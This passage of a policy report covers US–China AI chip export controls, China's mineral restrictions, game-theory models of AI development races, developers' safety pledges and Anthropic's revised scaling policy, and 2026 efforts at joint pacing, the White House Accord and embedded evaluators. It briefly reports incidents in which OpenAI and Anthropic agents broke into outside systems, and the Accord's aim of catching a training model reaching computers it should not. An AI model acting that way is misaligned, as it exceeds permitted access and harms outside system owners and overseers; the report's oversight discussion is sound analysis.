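| October 2022 | Bars the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells the weaker A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Bars the A800 and H800 | Nvidia sells the H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Sales stop, and Nvidia writes off $4.5 billion |
| July and August 2025 | Allows the H20 in return for 15% of revenue | Beijing discourages purchases, and few follow |
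| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allows the H200 for approved buyers | Beijing limits imports |

The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the American government's measure of processing performance. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists three conditions that the January 2026 rule set for the H200's sale: tests in the United States, checks on the buyer, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this tariff is charged on imports.

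Nobody has published the number of H200s that reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips and gave no reason. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites people who said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

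These figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold the whole stockpile in that quarter, each chip would have cost only $4,000. But a year earlier, a server with eight of them had cost about $300,000 in China, or more than $37,000 a chip. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong were sold at another time or not yet counted as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile is wrong.

### China's minerals

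China can also threaten export restrictions, and for some materials it needs no partners. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in chips and radar. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in the summer of 2023, soon after the Dutch decree. In December 2024, it responded to new American chip limits by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

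In April 2025 China put export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and weapons. In October it extended them to some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology, a measure that closely resembled the foreign direct product rule. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce that month, and China suspended the October measures and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits the mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the trade war.

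China has now suspended its metals ban until 27 January 2027 and its additional rare-earth controls until 10 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the China specialist Bonnie Glaser stresses that the general licensing rules remain and that exports to the American military are still forbidden. China can therefore resume the pressure quickly.

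In December 2025 the United States responded in part by starting Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration at the start, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign. The declaration is not binding and sets no limit on exports to China. The group may reduce its members' exposure to Chinese retaliation, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

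### Smuggled chips and rented ones

On 8 December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. The same day, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, had estimated earlier that year that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. That range is too wide to show much about how well the controls work, and court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught.

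Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The article also describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped divert Nvidia chips to China.

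An American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than the computing power of roughly 760 H200s. The rule also covers installed chips if their use changes, and requires licences for certain advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Enforcement will depend on data centres knowing who their customers really are, since a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary.

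### Did the limits slow Chinese AI?

Prices suggest the export limits made computing power scarce in China. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan there (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's source. A server with the newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell in China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports also contributed to the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

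It is less clear whether scarce chips held Chinese models back much. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but nobody knows how far behind they would have been without the controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If he is right, the controls had serious gaps, but the leading Chinese companies also still preferred Nvidia's chips to domestic ones.

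Opponents of the controls point to Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, says without giving a source that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 in all of 2025. The two counts may include different products, and Huawei could also have shipped chips that TSMC had earlier made for an intermediary. But if the higher figures are roughly right, American officials underestimated Huawei.

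The same article compares the controls with a 1998 law that treated American commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. Nvidia has similarly argued that Chinese customers who cannot buy its chips will fund the development of rival ones.

The argument is plausible for chips, because a ban gives Huawei customers it might otherwise have lost. But when Washington allowed the H200, Beijing held back imports and told companies to use Chinese processors where they could. China had also begun to subsidise its chip industry heavily in 2014, eight years before the American controls. More American sales would probably slow the move to Chinese chips less than Nvidia suggests, although the controls may have made Beijing more determined.

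Limits on chipmaking tools work differently because they restrict the factories that would have to make the replacement chips. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials by releasing a phone with a main chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on DUV machines. SMIC still has no EUV machines, and without them such chips are expensive to make in large numbers. The delays of 2023 came close to the most harmful combination for the coalition, which is to refuse the chips while selling the tools. This gives Chinese companies a protected market and the equipment to serve it.

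The limits have probably delayed Chinese AI somewhat by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, and have also given Chinese chip suppliers more customers. The evidence for the scarcity is better than the evidence for a long delay in AI. Sales of weaker chips that the rules allow ease the scarcity and leave Chinese suppliers with fewer extra customers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of one such chip, an Nvidia graphics card, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

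### What the partners see

ASML earned 33 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China and expected about 20 per cent in 2026. The United States is asking the Dutch to give up more of these sales, but it has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and has taken a share of the proceeds. European critics have noticed this double standard, as they noticed a similar one in the 1982 pipeline dispute. According to Mastanduno's account of CoCom, such double standards make allies less willing to follow the United States.

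A partner can also be hurt by a policy that the lead state then suspends. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. A day later the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands with a blacklisted Chinese owner. The government cited bad management and denied acting under American pressure. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. Within about six weeks the United States had suspended its new rule for a year as part of the truce with China, and the Dutch soon suspended their order too.

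In the calculation above, such reversals lower p, the chance that Washington will carry out its threat, which gives a partner less reason to join. They also make a partner's sacrifice look wasted if America then supplies the chips that the partner helped to withhold. So far, however, the Netherlands and Japan have kept their controls, and Washington's wavering has mainly made them resist new ones.

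The American government is also divided. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the Commerce Department's export bureau issue a rule it had not written. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work on this one. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi.

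Congress is trying to make American policy harder to reverse, with three bills attached to the annual defence bill.

| Bill | Main provision | Companies most affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limits remote access | Nvidia and other American chip designers |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | Chip designers and foreign data centres |
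| MATCH Act | Presses allies to match American limits on tools, then applies American law if they do not | ASML and Tokyo Electron |

A fixed ban would make American restraint more believable than a policy the president can change quickly. The AI Overwatch Act's original plan for individual licences was weaker than a fixed ban. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), Congress would have had 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution, which a president can veto.

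The MATCH Act, as introduced in April 2026, pressured allies instead of leading by example, giving them 150 days to adopt American standards. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might lose all its business in China (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). His government prefers to decide case by case.

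On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put all three bills into the defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that negotiators had softened the ban on servicing restricted machines to let companies such as ASML ask for American permission to service them. Congress must still pass the package, as it has every annual defence bill for half a century. If it does, American officials will first negotiate with the Dutch and the Japanese, then have to impose the controls on companies in any country that still refuses.

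## What AI developers promised, from 2023 to early 2026

Chip controls slow AI developers from outside. Developers can also restrain themselves, but ten years before the first pledges to do so, researchers were explaining why they might not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

### Models of a race

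Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

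Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses

s = μ/(en),

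or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. A larger μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than shortcuts. The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Less enmity always reduces the danger, and halving it lowers the 60 per cent in the table to 20 per cent.

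Three researchers at OpenAI later asked what would make developers more likely to hold back together. In the analysis by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a developer cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it can go on competing in everything else. Let p be the chance it gives to the other developer cooperating. It receives a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. It cooperates if

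pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and her colleagues derive from this five conditions that favour cooperation: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from joint restraint, a smaller loss from holding back alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse result if everyone defects. With the payoffs of the two sellers at the start of this report (3, 0, 5 and 1), no amount of trust is enough to make a developer cooperate. If fines or lost customers cut the gain from defecting alone from 5 to 2, the developer cooperates once p exceeds 0.5. If holding back alone also yields 0.5 instead of 0, p only has to exceed one third.

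The OpenAI researchers assumed that arriving early brings at least a moderate advantage, though they conceded that latecomers often do better in other industries. They also warned that very fast progress could make a long series of interactions more like a single one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can either race or practise pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety research can keep up.

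Suppose that racing together would raise each firm's profit by 20 per cent a year and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Keeping pace with safety would then raise profit by 10 per cent a year, so both firms do better by doing so if racing carries a steady disaster risk above about 10 per cent a year. That threshold is very high, but these firms care only about their own profits. They would slow down at a lower risk if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

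Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low enough. At intermediate levels either racing or pacing can be stable, and at high levels only pacing is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game with the same pattern, in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Mutual safety is stable only if unsafe play has at least a 51.5 per cent chance of losing everything, and it is the only stable result above about 92 per cent. Between those levels, the result depends on what each player expects of the other.

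The two main models differ on the effect of information. In the 2013 model, knowing more about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The difference probably comes from timing. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so a leader who sees a close rival can only cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, so they can also use the information to respond to a breach. This seems closer to the situation of AI companies, which release new AI systems every few months.

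### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

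No leading laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that the company was not yet training GPT-5. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

The letter gave developers little reason to expect restraint from one another. They had no agreed way to measure whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4, and nobody could inspect their training runs. A six-month pause would also have kept OpenAI from training anything better than GPT-4, while its competitors could have used the time to catch up. And the letter cited no dangerous ability found in a particular model, so a company that thought the danger remote could ignore the letter without contradicting its own tests.

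### A pause that starts with a failed test

Six months later, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a halt that would begin only when a test found danger. The scheme applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level. They test their models for dangerous abilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses work. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

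In a hypothetical case involving four companies, A, B and C have contracts with the same auditor and D does not. The auditor tests a model that A is still training and finds that it can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. A stops training that model and any other of similar design, size or training data. It also delays the release of these models, restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and holds back related research papers.

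The contracts allow the auditor to tell B and C. B has a similar model in training and stops too. C claims that its model is too different to count, and Alaga and Schuett leave open how to settle such a dispute. A isolates the failed model and finds, say, that its training data included laboratory manuals. A retrains the model to refuse such requests and adds filters. The auditor then runs broader and harder tests than the ones the model failed, and allows all three companies to resume when the model passes. D has no contract and has been training its own model throughout.

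| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement | Outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | Developers together |
| Shared auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor |
| Law | Outside auditor | A regulator, who can impose fines | The regulator |

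In the voluntary version, A could withhold the bad result or choose tests that it expected to pass. Under an agreement, A could pay the penalty and carry on if its lead was worth more than the penalty. Only a law would stop D, and only if the regulator could enforce it against D.

Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor offers the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept. Separate contracts with a third party might also avoid the antitrust problems of a direct agreement between competitors. But they do not set a danger threshold, perhaps the hardest part of the scheme. A threshold that is too low would stop work often and at great cost, while one that is too high would miss dangerous models. The scheme also requires developers not to release frontier models for anyone to download, because they could not withdraw them afterwards.

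In a survey of experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent of 51 respondents agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. The developers did not adopt the full scheme, but some of their later pledges resemble parts of it.

### Five sets of promises

Between 2023 and 2025 the leading developers made several joint pledges, most of them at a government's request.

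| Pledge | Who signed | What it asks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, then 9 more by July 2024 | Testing, security, public reporting and research | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | Risk thresholds, and no development or release if safeguards cannot keep risks below them | No penalty |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei | Testing, data security, transparency and safety research | No legal penalty |
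| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Sharing information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | No public penalty |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but not Meta | Risk assessment, and no going ahead if severe risks are unacceptable | Fines under the EU's AI Act for breaking the duties the code covers |

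Only the Seoul commitments and the EU code call for a company to stop anything. The Seoul signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. The signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese companies.

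The White House commitments were less demanding. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader had promised very little. The second group of companies signed a version that covered any model more powerful than each company's own best model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, has an agreement under which members can warn each other, as B and C were warned in the imagined case. The Forum does not limit what its members build, and a member that learns of a rival's dangerous result still decides alone how to respond.

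The EU code is voluntary only in that a company can refuse to sign it, as Meta did. The AI Act still binds any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, and signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission can enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

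Government backing may matter more than the wording of a promise. Askell and colleagues compared Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, with the institute that American nuclear power operators set up to inspect their own plants. Researchers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, probably in part because a government regulator works with it and can punish a plant.

### Did the companies keep their word?

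The White House pledges are the easiest to check, because companies signed them early and in the same words. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 items. They searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company one point for each item that its own documents showed it had fulfilled. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed in 76 per cent of the 480 cases and settled the rest with their co-authors.

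| Company | Items fulfilled |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The 16 companies scored about 53 per cent on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven scored zero on this commitment and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for it as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits those results. The next-lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

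The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated pictures and sound. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce either, so they scored points without doing anything. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent. All 16 also published their models' capabilities, which any seller would want to advertise.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent but secret defences against theft would score zero for them, though some secrecy about security is sensible. A company could also earn a point for a commitment while doing something that worked against its aim. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Vague wording also made scoring harder, since nobody can say exactly when a company has "advanced privacy".

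The scores also do not show that the pledges changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. The later group had almost as much time to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the early signers' existing business. If so, the pledge was a shallow agreement for the early signers, because it required little change from them.

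The safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul are even harder to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged twelve of them against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural for a young industry. More seriously, they found that many promises were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

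One remedy is to turn each promise into specific procedures before anyone reviews whether it has been kept. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends borrowing such procedures from existing auditing standards. A promise to limit access to a model's weights could become, for example, a list of authorised employees and a weekly check of the access records. Employees would find these procedures easier to follow than the original promise, and a reviewer would have less to interpret.

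### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Unlike a joint pledge, this promise did not depend on competitors making the same one.

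On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Strong protection against theft by governments, for example, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

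It still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have such risks under control, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. It makes no promise to delay in a close race with even one careless competitor.

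Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It had not yet faced that choice, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had influenced its decision.

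In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described what it had learned from using the policy for two and a half years. Its models had begun to pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The safeguards required so far had been affordable, but one company might be unable to implement some of the later ones alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgement that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

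Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI at first disliked the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that the change makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers may now weaken their own promises. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable warning, which might have moved others to act. Anthropic's new reports may not have that effect, since the company can describe a risk as too high and still defend the release. The company also largely assesses itself, because the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

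They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old promise gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. They thought it better to drop a promise the company would not follow openly than to keep it. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

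How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm its promise had been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy, but he concedes that people could easily think it had bound itself. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. By 2024, the second version had widened this exception to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards, so the promise already depended on what others did.

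However, Anthropic's default has changed from strict safeguards that it could relax if a competitor was careless to weaker ones that it tightens if it has a clear lead or its competitors prove careful. Developers know little about each other's unreleased models, so the default will probably apply in most cases. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and the latest version still included an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

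## AI developers try to slow down together, June to December 2026

Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone in February 2026, but in a June essay it offered to pause if other developers verifiably did so too. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic recalls calling this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. The offer required nothing of Anthropic until somebody accepted it, but a company that wanted a joint pause and feared being the only one to stop would have made the same offer. Verification was the hard part, as it had been with the open letter of 2023.

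On 2 June, an American executive order created a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. Such tests come after most of the training, so a developer that took part could still train its next model as fast as it liked. In July, employees of AI companies added pressure with a letter.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work because of accidents in which their own AI agents broke into outside systems, and neither company made its pause depend on what the other did. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned training run when it announced this. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control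 Question* (2026), it later spoke of a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

### The plan of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents that misbehaved as OpenAI's had might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time, but that an extra year or two of safety work with current models could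 greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would help them do this, because such an agreement could bring an antitrust suit. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step by itself, and it committed to it immediately.

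Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and supporting access for evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) competes with both, also agreed. The replies made other developers more likely to take the first step, but did not settle how much anyone would slow down.

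### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended but did not sign. Microsoft had, however, signed the White House pledges of 2023.

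The Accord has four layers of safeguards. The first is the developer's technical controls, which should detect dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or chemistry, as well as incidents such as a model in training getting into a computer it was not supposed to reach. Second, an internal team checks whether the controls work and has faults repaired. Third, an external auditor or evaluator assesses the whole system. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

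The Accord limits neither capability nor speed, so a company could do all this and start training a much more capable model the next day. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method. The signatories are to develop standards at regular meetings, and governments may later put the measures into law. No court can enforce the Accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

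On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Whether a company names its auditor, but not how much the auditor sees |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Whether an announcement appears and how specific it is |
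| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether the standards differ between companies, if they publish them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether a company reports a meeting, but not whether the review was thorough |

Outsiders can therefore check more easily whether the arrangements exist than whether they work. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", but 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), drawing on the American news site Semafor, notes that the parties have not fully defined these areas. Until they do, two companies can meet the same deadline while monitoring different things.

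### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could give outsiders better evidence. Amodei wanted them to report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

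| Level of access | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, apart from redactions |
| Third | Employee-like access | Same as the second level |

Only METR has third-level access so far. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, has first-level access and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified, provided it does not reveal the removed information. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable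 control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

METR has shown that outsiders can measure the pace of AI progress inside a company. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated in November that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Any agreement on pacing would need estimates like these. With access to internal tools and staff, METR could probably also notice if a large training run began before its announced date, because such a run occupies many people and chips.

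The team would find it harder to trace an improvement in a model's design because it has no access to the architecture. It also cannot see what Google or a Chinese developer is doing, and with only six people it will miss things. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomes the access but thinks such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

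Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR could act as a check. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Anthropic could also take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the rule against vetoes answers part of the criticism. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but it still chooses its own evaluator. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered the promised access, partly because both have intellectual property to hide.

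In a joint slowdown, evaluators matter most because they affect how quickly developers learn that a rival has broken the agreement. METR might notice a breach within days, but OpenAI would not find out until METR published its findings, possibly with redactions. If only some developers let evaluators in, those developers cannot tell whether the rest are slowing down.

### Anthropic's delay

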